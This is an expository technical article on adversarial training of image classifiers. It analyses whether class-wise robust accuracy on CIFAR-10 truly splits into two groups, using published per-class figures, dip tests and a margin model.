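# Why Class-by-Class Robust Accuracy Splits into Two Groups under Adversarial Training

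## Adversarial training and accuracy measured class by class

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small malicious changes to its input by training it on pictures that an attack has altered to mislead it. The trained network makes far fewer mistakes under attack, but the protection varies by class. It may recognise seven in ten attacked ships but only two in ten attacked cats. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* that, on a standard ten-class test, the class accuracies gather around two peaks, one low and one high. They left the cause to future work.

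### Adversarial examples and the training objective

A classifier turns an image into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier gets wrong even though it differs very slightly from one the classifier gets right. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the attacker adds a faint layer of noise, the network labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

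The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker may alter an image. In the setting considered here, the attacker may change every colour value, but none by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 8 of those steps, written 8/255. The budget has to be limited because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker allowed more than half the colour range could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell them apart.

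The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct class, δ the change made to the image, θ the weights of the network, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. The formula is read from the inside out.

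The inner part is the attack. With the weights held fixed, it looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget and computes, for every colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each value one small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has overstepped the budget, and repeats:

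$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the pulling back. Zhi and colleagues trained with ten such steps of 2/255 each.

The outer part is ordinary training. With the altered images held fixed, the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The attack then starts again on a new batch of images, against the new weights. By Danskin's theorem, under certain conditions, a gradient descent step computed at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss. Those conditions do not strictly hold for modern networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but in their experiments the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. Their larger network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training but only 87.3% after adversarial training.

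The adversarial training objective averages the loss over all images equally and has no term for individual classes. A lower loss on ships can therefore offset a higher loss on cats, and the objective does not penalise the difference between them.

TRADES, the most widely used variant, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts. One part consists of images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The other consists of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes from one class to another, so that an attacker can push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

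$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to penalise any change in the network's output under attack. This second term does not use the correct label, so it penalises a stable wrong answer no more than a stable right one.

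The parameter β, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as 1/λ, sets the relative weight of the two terms. They raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, the ten-class image collection used in most of this research. Accuracy on test images under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Later work mostly sets β to 6, as Zhi and colleagues did.

### Attacks as measuring instruments

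The inner search also serves to test the trained network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Most published figures come from three attacks.

- PGD, described above, usually carries its number of steps in its name, so that PGD-20 takes twenty.
- CW takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016); the version common in these tests keeps the PGD procedure but maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one.
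- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four different attacks and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Anyone can confirm the examples it does find by running the network on them. A stronger attack misses fewer, so it gives a lower and more trustworthy figure. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

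Poor searches for adversarial examples have more than once made networks look more robust than they are. PGD can fail, for example, when a network is so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, with drops of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack has since become the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up in *RobustBench* (2020) because so many evaluations had overstated robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) ran its experiments on ten CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard, whose robust accuracies range from 43.21% to 70.69%.

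### From one average to ten numbers

All the figures so far are averages over a whole test set. Class-wise robust accuracy breaks the average up. For class k with n_k test images it is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i') = k\big]$$

where x′ᵢ is the attacked version of test image i and the bracket counts 1 if the network still predicts class k and 0 if it does not. When all classes have the same number of test images, the ordinary robust accuracy is the plain mean of the A_k. A mean of 50% is compatible with ten classes at 50%, and equally with five at 80% and five at 20%.

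CIFAR-10 has equal classes. It holds 60,000 small colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images for each class. Four classes are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck) and six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse). Four other collections come up often in this literature:

- SVHN has 10 classes, the digits, cut from photographs.
- STL-10 has 10 classes, with larger pictures and nearly the same list as CIFAR-10, a monkey taking the place of the frog.
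- CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 superclasses (broader categories) of five, with only 100 test images per class.
- ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

Researchers reported the unevenness in 2020 and 2021. It surprised people because accuracy is usually unequal when some classes have fewer training images than others. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found large differences between classes on datasets with equal numbers of images per class. They warned that an average can hide low accuracy on an important class, such as pedestrians for a self-driving car. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave the problem its current name, robust fairness, where "fairness" means only that robustness is evenly spread over the classes.

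The two groups described ordinary training differently. Xu and colleagues called its class differences negligible, whereas Benz and colleagues held that they already exist and that adversarial training widens them. The numbers of Xu and colleagues fit the second description better. After ordinary training their network misclassified 11.3% of unaltered cats and 1.8% of unaltered automobiles, a gap of 9.5 points. After adversarial training the figures were 34.8% and 6.1%, a gap of 28.7 points. Under attack, the adversarially trained network lost 82.7% of the cats and 34.3% of the automobiles. (The ordinarily trained network lost every image of both classes, so in that one sense it was perfectly even.)

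In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) found gaps between classes on all six datasets, from 6 points on the simple handwritten digits of MNIST to about 80 on ImageNet. They proposed two summary measures, the variance of the class accuracies and the difference in accuracy between the best and worst classes. On CIFAR-10, the variance was 28 times as large after adversarial training as after ordinary training, and the difference was five times as large.

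Class-wise accuracy also depends on the attack, and some classes are affected more than others. In the main comparison of Zhi and colleagues, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized network) with standard adversarial training averaged 49.57% accuracy against PGD-100 and 47.01% against AutoAttack, a relative drop of about a twentieth. Its worst-class accuracy fell from 22.0% to 18.8%, a relative drop of about a seventh.

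Tian and colleagues concluded that the extra success of stronger attacks comes mainly from the weak classes, but their table supports this only loosely. When they replaced a one-step attack with PGD on a network trained by the standard method, the four classes with below-average accuracy (bird, cat, deer and dog) lost 14.3 points on average and the other six lost 12.7. Cat lost 16.2 and automobile 9.6, which fits the claim, but frog, a fairly robust class, lost 16.5. A change of attack can therefore shift accuracy by different amounts in different classes, so it would be unwise to compare one class under PGD with another under AutoAttack.

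### Uneven, or split in two

Zhi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. Its robust accuracy is 71.9% for ship and 21.2% for cat, a gap of 50.7 points. The gap alone doesn't show how the other eight classes are distributed between these two. They could be spread evenly, or they could cluster near both ends and leave the middle empty.

The usual measures do not show which of these is the case. Suppose ten classes have robust accuracies of 27.5%, 32.5%, 37.5% and so on up to 72.5%, while in a second set five classes are at 35.6% and five at 64.4%. Both sets have a mean of 50% and a variance of about 206, but the first is evenly spaced and the second forms two groups 28.8 points apart. Worst-class accuracy, which most proposed remedies aim to raise, also does not show whether the classes form two groups, because it describes only one class.

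An uneven spread of robust accuracy across classes and a split into two groups need different explanations. A spread requires only that classes vary in difficulty by degree and that adversarial training magnifies the differences. Most published theories of robust fairness give this kind of explanation. A split also requires either that the classes themselves fall into two kinds or that something in the training drives them away from intermediate accuracies.

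## The two peaks and the classes that form them

Zhi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of seven methods, attacked every network with AutoAttack and plotted the distribution of the ten class accuracies. They described all seven distributions as bimodal, meaning each has two peaks. After standard adversarial training, the peaks are at about 23% and 60%. After TRADES, they are near 27% and 64%, still 37 points apart. The peaks are closer together with the other five methods, which all try to strengthen the weak classes.

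The seven matching results are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be, because all seven networks share the same architecture, training set and test images. If some of the ten classes are much harder than the rest, every method will do worse on those classes.

Zhi and colleagues used the peaks mainly to compare methods, counting a smaller distance between them as fairer, and did not name the classes under each peak. Elsewhere, they suggest that robustness is uneven because some classes resemble each other more than others, but they do not connect this to the peaks. In their conclusion, they say they plan to "investigate the underlying causes of the bimodal distribution phenomenon". Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, cite the paper as one of several attempts to even out robustness during training. They do not discuss the peaks, although their own class-by-class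 scores are relevant.

### How many classes lie under each peak

The peak positions and the average accuracy are enough for a rough count. Suppose that every class sat exactly on one of the two peaks, with a share s of the classes on the upper one. With the upper peak at H, the lower at L and the average accuracy at A,

$$A = sH + (1-s)L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{A-L}{H-L}$$

For standard adversarial training, which averages 47.01%, the estimated share of classes in the upper peak is (47.01 − 23)/(60 − 23), or about 0.65. For TRADES, which averages 49.52%, it is about 0.61. Roughly six of the ten classes should therefore belong to the upper peak.

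The weak point of this estimate is that a peak is not a group mean. A peak marks the accuracy around which classes lie most densely, and one straggler can pull the mean of a small group well away from it. To see how much this matters, one can fix the number of upper classes and work out what the lower ones would have to average after standard training:

- If six classes average 60%, the other four must average 27.5%. That is plausible for a group with its peak at 23% and its worst member at 18.8%.
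- If five classes average 60%, the other five must average 34%, which is 11 points above the lower peak.
- If seven classes average 60%, the other three must average 16.7%. This is impossible, because the worst class scores 18.8%.

The upper group could still contain seven classes if it averages about 57%, three points below its peak. For TRADES, the average would have to be about five points below the peak. Six upper classes is therefore the best guess for both networks, though the arithmetic alone isn't enough to confirm it.

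### The four weak classes

Tian and colleagues published per-class accuracies for four training methods and five attacks. They used a WideResNet, which is much larger than the ResNet-18. Besides standard adversarial training and TRADES, they tested MART, which gives more weight to images the network gets wrong, and HE (hypersphere embedding), which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length. The first four columns below give robust accuracy in percent under PGD-20. The last gives the standard network's accuracy under a query-based attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

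| Class | Standard | TRADES | MART | HE | Standard, query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 34.5 | 31.4 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 | 37.7 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 41.0 | 43.7 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 60.1 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 64.4 |
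| Airplane | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 67.5 |
| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Automobile | 71.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 77.7 |

After standard training, accuracy under PGD is between 25.3% and 39.1% for bird, cat, deer and dog, and between 57.4% and 71.6% for the other six classes. The gap between the two groups, from bird to frog, is 18.3 points. This is too large to come from chance in the choice of test images, since with 1,000 images per class the standard error of each figure is only about 1.5 points. The table does not show how much the gap would vary across repeated training runs of the same network.

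In this network, the upper group is fairly compact, with neighbouring classes at most 4.8 points apart. The lower group is less compact because cat is an outlier. Deer, dog and bird lie within 2.4 points of one another, but cat lies 11.4 points below deer.

The same four classes have the lowest robust accuracy under the other three methods. The gap between these classes and the rest is 15.4 points for TRADES, 19.4 for MART and 13.4 for HE. Classes change places within a group (bird has lower robust accuracy than deer after TRADES but higher after MART), but none moves between groups.

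This agrees with the count of six upper classes from the peaks, and with a remark by Zhi and colleagues that cat and deer are the most vulnerable classes in their comparison. However, the two groups in the standard network of Tian and colleagues average 34.9% and 63.7%, a gap of 28.8 points, while the peaks are 37 points apart. Some of that difference may come from comparing means with peaks, and some from the different network and the weaker attack.

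### Animals, vehicles and the frog

The high group contains all four CIFAR-10 vehicles and two of the six animals, frog and horse, so the split only partly follows the dataset's two superclasses, animals and vehicles. Frog and horse are each at least 18 points above the best of the other four animals. Robust accuracy among the six animals runs from 25.3% to 59.5%, which covers most of the range across all ten classes.

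A variance decomposition shows how much worse the animal–vehicle division fits. The variance of the ten class accuracies is the sum of two parts, the variation inside the groups and the variation between them. For two groups, with a share p of the classes in one of them, the second part is

$$V_{\text{between}} = p(1-p)\,(\bar A_{\text{high}} - \bar A_{\text{low}})^2$$

where the barred terms are the two group means. For the four–six division of the standard network this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 28.8², or about 199, out of a total variance of 224. The division thus accounts for 89% of the variance between classes. Vehicles average 66.3% and animals 42.8%, and the same formula gives 133, or 59%.

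| Share of variance accounted for (%) | Standard | TRADES | MART | HE | Standard, query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, cat, deer, dog against the rest | 89 | 86 | 90 | 86 | 73 |
| The same with frog in the low group | 73 | 76 | 71 | 67 | 76 |
| Animals against vehicles | 59 | 57 | 54 | 49 | 69 |

The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because the best dividing line explains a large share of the variance in almost any set of values. For ten evenly spaced classes, it would explain 73% with a four–six split and 76% with a five–five split. The 89% is higher than either, but a proper test is needed to tell whether it establishes two clusters among only ten classes.

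The comparison with animals and vehicles is also somewhat unfair, because that division comes from the meaning of the classes, whereas the four–six division comes from their accuracies. A fairer check is to see whether the four weakest classes in one network are also the weakest in others. There are 210 ways to pick four classes out of ten, so agreement would be unlikely if the order of the classes were random. Tian and colleagues report 20 combinations of training method and attack, and bird, cat, deer and dog are the four weakest classes in 19 of them. The exception is TRADES under the query-based attack, where frog scores lower (56.9%) than dog (61.7%). These 20 results come from only four networks, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be.

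Researchers disagree about which group frog belongs to. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided CIFAR-10 into five easy classes (airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck) and five hard ones, including frog. They ranked the training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then checked which classes supplied the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. Under a strong attack, their standard adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 67.6% on the easy classes and 36.0% on the hard ones.

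That difference of 31.6 points is weak evidence of a gap, since any ranking cut in half gives two halves with different means. Ten classes spread evenly from 25% to 72% would show a difference of 26 points between the halves. Lee and colleagues used the two halves to check that their training method helped hard classes as well as easy ones. In Tian and colleagues' PGD figures, moving frog to the low group reduces the share of variance explained by the grouping by 10 to 19 points under all four training methods, so by that measure frog belongs in the high group.

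The two results need not conflict, because a class may contain many images that are slow to learn and the network may still classify more than half of that class's test images correctly under attack. Zhi and colleagues list frog, bird, cat, deer and dog as the classes that their network most often confuses under attack.

### Where the gap closes

The size of the gap depends on the attack. The standard network of Tian and colleagues still has a gap of 18.3 points between its fourth and fifth weakest classes under a one-step attack, and 14.5 points under CW. The gap nearly disappears under the two remaining attacks, which do not have access to the network's gradients.

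One of these, the transfer-based attack, creates its altered images using a separate, ordinarily trained network and then tries them on the target. The attack is weak, and the standard network still classifies 80.2% of the images correctly. Accuracy is between 68.3% and 71.0% for cat, dog and bird, 78.9% for deer, and 82.9% for horse, the next class up. Under this attack, deer is closer to the strong classes than to the weak ones.

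The query-based attack feeds trial images to the target network and uses the outputs to improve the images. Under this attack, robust accuracy ranges from 31.4% to 77.7% across the classes. Cat is again well below the others, but adjacent classes among the rest are at most 6.6 points apart. Dog and frog, which are on opposite sides of the gap under PGD, are at 49.0% and 53.7%. The four–six division accounts for 73% of the variance, the same share as it would if the classes were evenly spread.

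Tian and colleagues ran this attack on 2,000 images, only 200 per class, so the standard error is about 3.5 points for each figure and about 5 points for a difference between two classes. A sample this small doesn't necessarily hide the gap, since the CW figures also rest on 200 images per class and show a clear one. Here, changes in two classes mostly fill the gap. Compared with PGD, accuracy is 10.4 points higher for dog and 3.7 points lower for frog, while no other class moves by more than about 6 points. Dog also rises by 11 to 18 points in the other three networks. Either the attack is especially poor at finding adversarial examples for dog images, or the sample happened to contain easy dog images.

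In either case, the PGD figure for dogs is more trustworthy, because an image that PGD can turn into an adversarial example is not robust, even if another attack fails on it. Taking the lower of the two figures for each class still leaves a gap of 14.6 points between the groups, from bird at 39.1% to frog at 53.7%. The query-based results are therefore weak evidence against a gap in the network's true robustness.

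A stronger attack can widen the gap between the groups. Tian and colleagues noticed that PGD often stalls on images where the network spreads its confidence over several classes. Their variant, Temperature-PGD, multiplies the network's class scores by a constant before computing the loss, which gives the search a clearer direction. On the standard network, this lowers average robust accuracy by only 0.3 points. On HE, an extreme case whose confidences are unusually flat, it lowers the average from 60.7% to 50.4%, with drops of 16.9 points for cat and 24.9 for deer. The four weak classes then average 28.9% and the other six 64.8%. The gap grows from 28.3 to 35.9 points, close to the 37 points that Zhi and colleagues found between their peaks with AutoAttack.

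### Confidence scores for 17 more networks

Shah and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard class by class, without attacking them. For an image x with correct class y, their score is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\cdot\max\Big\{\sigma_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y}\sigma_j(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

where σ is the network's confidence in each class. The score of a class is the average over its images. It serves as a lower bound on the change that an attacker needs, measured by the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 norm) and not by the largest change to any one colour value.

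These scores show whether the same classes are weak in networks from many teams. They can't confirm or refute peaks in accuracy, because they don't measure robust accuracy. A class may get a middling score because the network is moderately confident about nearly all its images, or because it is very confident about half of them and wrong about the rest.

Bird, cat, deer and dog have the four lowest scores in all 17 networks. Cat is lowest in 13 and dog in four. Tian and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both conclude from such consistency that a class is weak mainly because of the data, not the training method. The evidence supports that conclusion about which classes are weak, but not about the gap between the two groups, because only five of the 17 networks have their largest step between the fourth and fifth weakest classes.

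In some networks, all the scores are so low that the steps between them mean little. In one, all ten classes score between 0.047 and 0.158, and deer and frog differ by only 0.006. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues can guarantee each score only to within 0.069. The actual errors are probably much smaller than this worst-case bound, but differences of a few thousandths are still too small to interpret.

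The networks with higher scores are more informative. In each of the six below, bird has the highest robust accuracy of the four weak classes, and airplane has the lowest in the high group, excluding frog.

| Network | Cat | Bird | Frog | Airplane | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi 28, generated images | 0.144 | 0.265 | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.502 |
| Rebuffi 70, generated images | 0.166 | 0.302 | 0.430 | 0.414 | 0.527 |
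| Rebuffi, extra data | 0.283 | 0.373 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.616 |
| Gowal, extra data | 0.288 | 0.391 | 0.459 | 0.549 | 0.636 |
| Augustin, no extra data | 0.242 | 0.435 | 0.548 | 0.486 | 0.628 |
| Augustin, extra data | 0.335 | 0.463 | 0.518 | 0.579 | 0.654 |

The two Rebuffi networks trained with generated images keep a clear gap, with no class between bird and airplane, and frog lies just above airplane. In all three networks trained with extra data, frog lies between the two groups, well separated from both. Comparisons between networks from the same team suggest how this happens. Between the larger Rebuffi network with generated images and the one with extra data, every class gains, but frog gains only 0.011, while airplane gains 0.114 and dog 0.147. Between the two Augustin networks, frog is the only class that loses accuracy. The networks in each pair may also differ in other ways, so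 this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, the gap closes in these networks because frog does not improve as the other strong classes do, while bird, cat, deer and dog remain the weakest four.

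## Whether ten classes can show two clusters

Each class's robust accuracy is known quite precisely. Sampling error is about 1.5 points, and retraining the network adds a similar amount. *DAFA* (2024) reports that, after TRADES, the worst class scored 7.7% on STL-10, with a deviation of 1.0 point between training runs, and 1.3% on CIFAR-100, with a deviation of 0.9. Classes with accuracies nearer 50% may vary somewhat more, but errors of this size can't produce the 18-point gap between bird and frog.

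The shape of the distribution is much less certain, because it rests on only ten values, however many images were used to measure each one. The PGD results of Tian and colleagues do show a wide gap among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But the claim that adversarial training tends to divide classes into two kinds is about classes in general, and CIFAR-10 is a non-random sample of only ten.

### How smoothing creates and removes a peak

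Ten points on a line have no peaks until someone smooths them into a curve. The usual method, kernel density estimation, centres a small bell curve on each value and adds the bell curves up:

$$\hat f_h(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-A_k}{h}\right)$$

Here A_k is the accuracy of class k, n is the number of classes, φ is the standard normal density, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each bell curve. When h is small, each isolated class has its own peak, and these peaks merge into one as h grows. Zhi and colleagues report where their peaks lie, but they do not mention a smoothing method or bandwidth in their description of the plot.

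With only ten values, the number of peaks depends heavily on the bandwidth. For Tian and colleagues' standard network under PGD, the curve has exactly two peaks when the bandwidth is between about 4.4 and 10.1 points. Below that range, cat splits off as a third peak, and above it only one peak remains.

Common automatic rules set the bandwidth by multiplying the standard deviation of the values (15.8 points here) by n^(−1/5) and by a constant between 0.9 and 1.06. This gives bandwidths from 9.0 to 10.6 points, so some of these rules produce two peaks and others one. At a bandwidth of 10, the lower peak is only a slight bump near 40%, with a trough near 43%. A plot of these ten values with default settings could therefore show either shape.

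### Two tests for a second peak

Silverman's bandwidth test finds the smallest smoothing bandwidth that leaves a single peak, here 10.1 points. It then draws many samples of ten from the smoothed curve and counts how many need a larger bandwidth to show a single peak. If few do, the data probably come from a distribution with more than one peak.

The test rarely detects anything in small samples. In the simulations of *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016), it almost never raised a false alarm, even when set to allow one in 10% of samples. A test this strict is also more likely to miss real second peaks. Hall and York's correction works better in large samples, but in small ones its false alarm rate is still below the set level.

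The dip test of Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, needs no bandwidth. It starts from F_n(x), the share of classes with an accuracy of at most x, which climbs by a tenth at each of the ten classes. For a distribution with one peak, the corresponding curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the distance from F_n to the closest curve of that kind:

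$$D = \inf_{G\ \text{unimodal}}\ \sup_x\, |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012) proves that the dip of n different values lies between 1/(2n) and 1/4, so for ten classes it can range from 0.05 to 0.25.

For the standard network, the dip comes from deer, dog and bird. F_n rises from 0.1 to 0.4 across these three classes, between 36.7% and 39.1%, then stays flat until frog at 57.4%. The closest one-peaked curve has its peak among the strong classes, so its slope cannot decrease before then. A straight line from 0.1 at deer to 0.4 at frog reaches only 0.135 at bird, which is 0.265 below F_n. Shifting the curve up by half this gap gives a dip of about 0.133.

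The p-value is the probability that ten values drawn at random from a flat distribution would have a dip at least this large. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the flat distribution as a borderline case because it has no second peak but is harder than a bell curve to distinguish from a two-peaked distribution. Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* tabulates the results of a million simulated samples for each sample size. For ten values, the dip has to reach about 0.14 to be significant at the 5% level, and a dip of 0.133 has a p-value of about 0.09. Mächler judged a p-value of 0.087 for a different dataset to be insufficient evidence against a single peak.

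The result depends heavily on one class, cat. If cat had scored 36% instead of 25.3%, the weak group would have been compact and the p-value would have been below 0.01. Cat's low score widens the gap between the best and worst classes but weakens the statistical case for two groups.

A p-value of 0.09 is also weak evidence that there is only one peak. Suppose the classes really formed two groups, with four drawn from a normal distribution around 34.9% and six from one around 63.7%, each with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Ten classes spaced as expected from these distributions would have a dip of about 0.115, so the test would usually miss the division. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments that come in two sizes, had the same problem. Small samples from a flat distribution often had a larger dip than small samples from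 a population with two real forms.

The test works well with enough data. Mächler obtained a p-value of about 0.002 on 272 waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, a standard example of two-peaked data.

### Choosing the division after seeing the figures

A simpler rule compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside them. If the groups are equally large and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their combined distribution has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A bell curve bends upwards only beyond one standard deviation from its centre, so the midpoint between the groups is a trough only if it lies further than that from both centres. If the groups are split four to six, the means must be more than about 2.4 standard deviations apart.

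The two groups in the standard network easily meet this condition. The standard deviation within them is 5 to 6 points, so their means are about five standard deviations apart.

However, the rule assumes that someone assigned the classes to groups before looking at their accuracies. Here the accuracies determined the groups, which makes any set of values look divided. Cutting a normal distribution in half gives two halves whose means are 2.6 of their own standard deviations apart. For a flat distribution, the figure is 3.5. Both satisfy the rule, although neither distribution has two peaks.

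The same problem inflates the share of variance that the division accounts for, even when the classes are not evenly spaced. Splitting a normal population in two at the best point accounts for about 64% of its variance. Small samples tend to give higher figures because the cut can fall in gaps that arise by chance. Ten values placed at the average positions of a normal sample give 69%, and real samples are less regular, so some can come closer to the observed 89% by chance.

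We can calculate exactly how likely a gap this wide is to arise by chance. If the weakest and strongest classes are fixed and the other eight fall uniformly at random between them, the probability that a particular gap between neighbours covers at least a share g of the range is (1 − g)⁸. For the standard network, the gap from bird to frog is 18.3 points out of a range of 46.3, or 40%, so this probability is 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the nine gaps is this wide is 16%. It falls to 5% if we count only gaps with at least four classes on each side as a division into two groups.

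The table applies both methods to the four networks of Tian and colleagues under PGD.

| | Standard | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.133 | 0.088 |
| p-value of the dip test | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a gap this wide anywhere | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a gap this wide with four classes on each side | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

None of the four dips is significant at the 5% level. Chance would fairly rarely produce the gaps seen in the standard and MART networks, but the gaps in TRADES and HE are ordinary for ten scattered values. The evidence for two groups on CIFAR-10 is therefore suggestive at best, and it does not establish the two peaks as a property of adversarial training.

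### More networks do not add classes

Even a thousand training runs would give only ten average accuracies, one for each class. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would reduce the error in each average, but if the averages happen to fall into two groups because of which ten classes are in the dataset, every run will show the same two groups.

Using different training methods and architectures helps only a little more, because robust networks tend to fail on the same images. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) attacked 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks with a strong variant of PGD. All 17 classified 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly and another 2,471 incorrectly, so the networks were all right or all wrong on 58% of the images. If their errors were independent and each network were right about half the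 time, we would expect this to happen on less than one image.

Most of the images the networks got wrong came from the same four weak classes, but we can't infer from this how well the networks would classify images from an eleventh class.

### Whether a smooth range of margins could produce two peaks

Classes might vary smoothly in difficulty and still appear to form two groups, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest decision boundary, and an attack can succeed when that distance is less than ε. Classes with margins well below ε would cluster near 0%, and those with margins well above it near 100%.

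To test this idea, suppose that the margins inside each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the same for every class. (An image that the network misclassifies without an attack counts as having a negative margin.) Let m_k be the amount by which the average margin of class k exceeds ε. The robust accuracy of the class is then

$$A_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau}\right)$$

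where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose also that m_k varies smoothly from class to class, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Writing q for Φ⁻¹(a), the density f of classes at accuracy a satisfies

$$\log f(a) = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\tau^2}{s^2}\right)q^2 + \frac{\tau\mu}{s^2}\,q$$

The right-hand side is quadratic in q, so it has at most one turning point. If margins vary less between classes than within them (s < τ), that point is the distribution's only peak. If they vary more between classes (s > τ), it is a trough, and the classes concentrate toward 0% and 100%. Neither case gives two interior peaks, such as those at 23% and 60%.

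Converting the standard network's ten PGD accuracies to q gives values with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so s is about 0.4τ. The model then predicts a single peak at about 53%, in the middle of the gap between the bird and frog accuracies, where no class falls.

This conclusion depends partly on the assumed shape of the margins. If the margins inside a class follow a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, two interior peaks become possible, but only when the log-odds of the class accuracies, log(A/(1 − A)), have a standard deviation above √2, or about 1.4. The standard deviation for the ten PGD figures is 0.63, so the logistic assumption also leads to one peak.

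A smooth range of average margins therefore does not explain a split on CIFAR-10. If the two peaks are real, either the average margins fall into groups, or the spread of margins within a class varies from class to class in a way that creates the gap. The model may be more relevant to datasets where robust accuracy is low and many classes are close to 0%.

### Datasets other than CIFAR-10

SVHN and STL-10 also have only ten classes each, so they can add at most two more small samples. Tian and colleagues plot the robustness of all ten classes during training on both datasets, but give no table of class accuracies like the one for CIFAR-10. Zhi and colleagues give only the average and the worst class. Their results after standard training, under AutoAttack, were as follows.

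| Dataset | Average (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 18.8 |
| SVHN | 47.3 | 31.9 |
| STL-10 | 33.9 | 5.8 |

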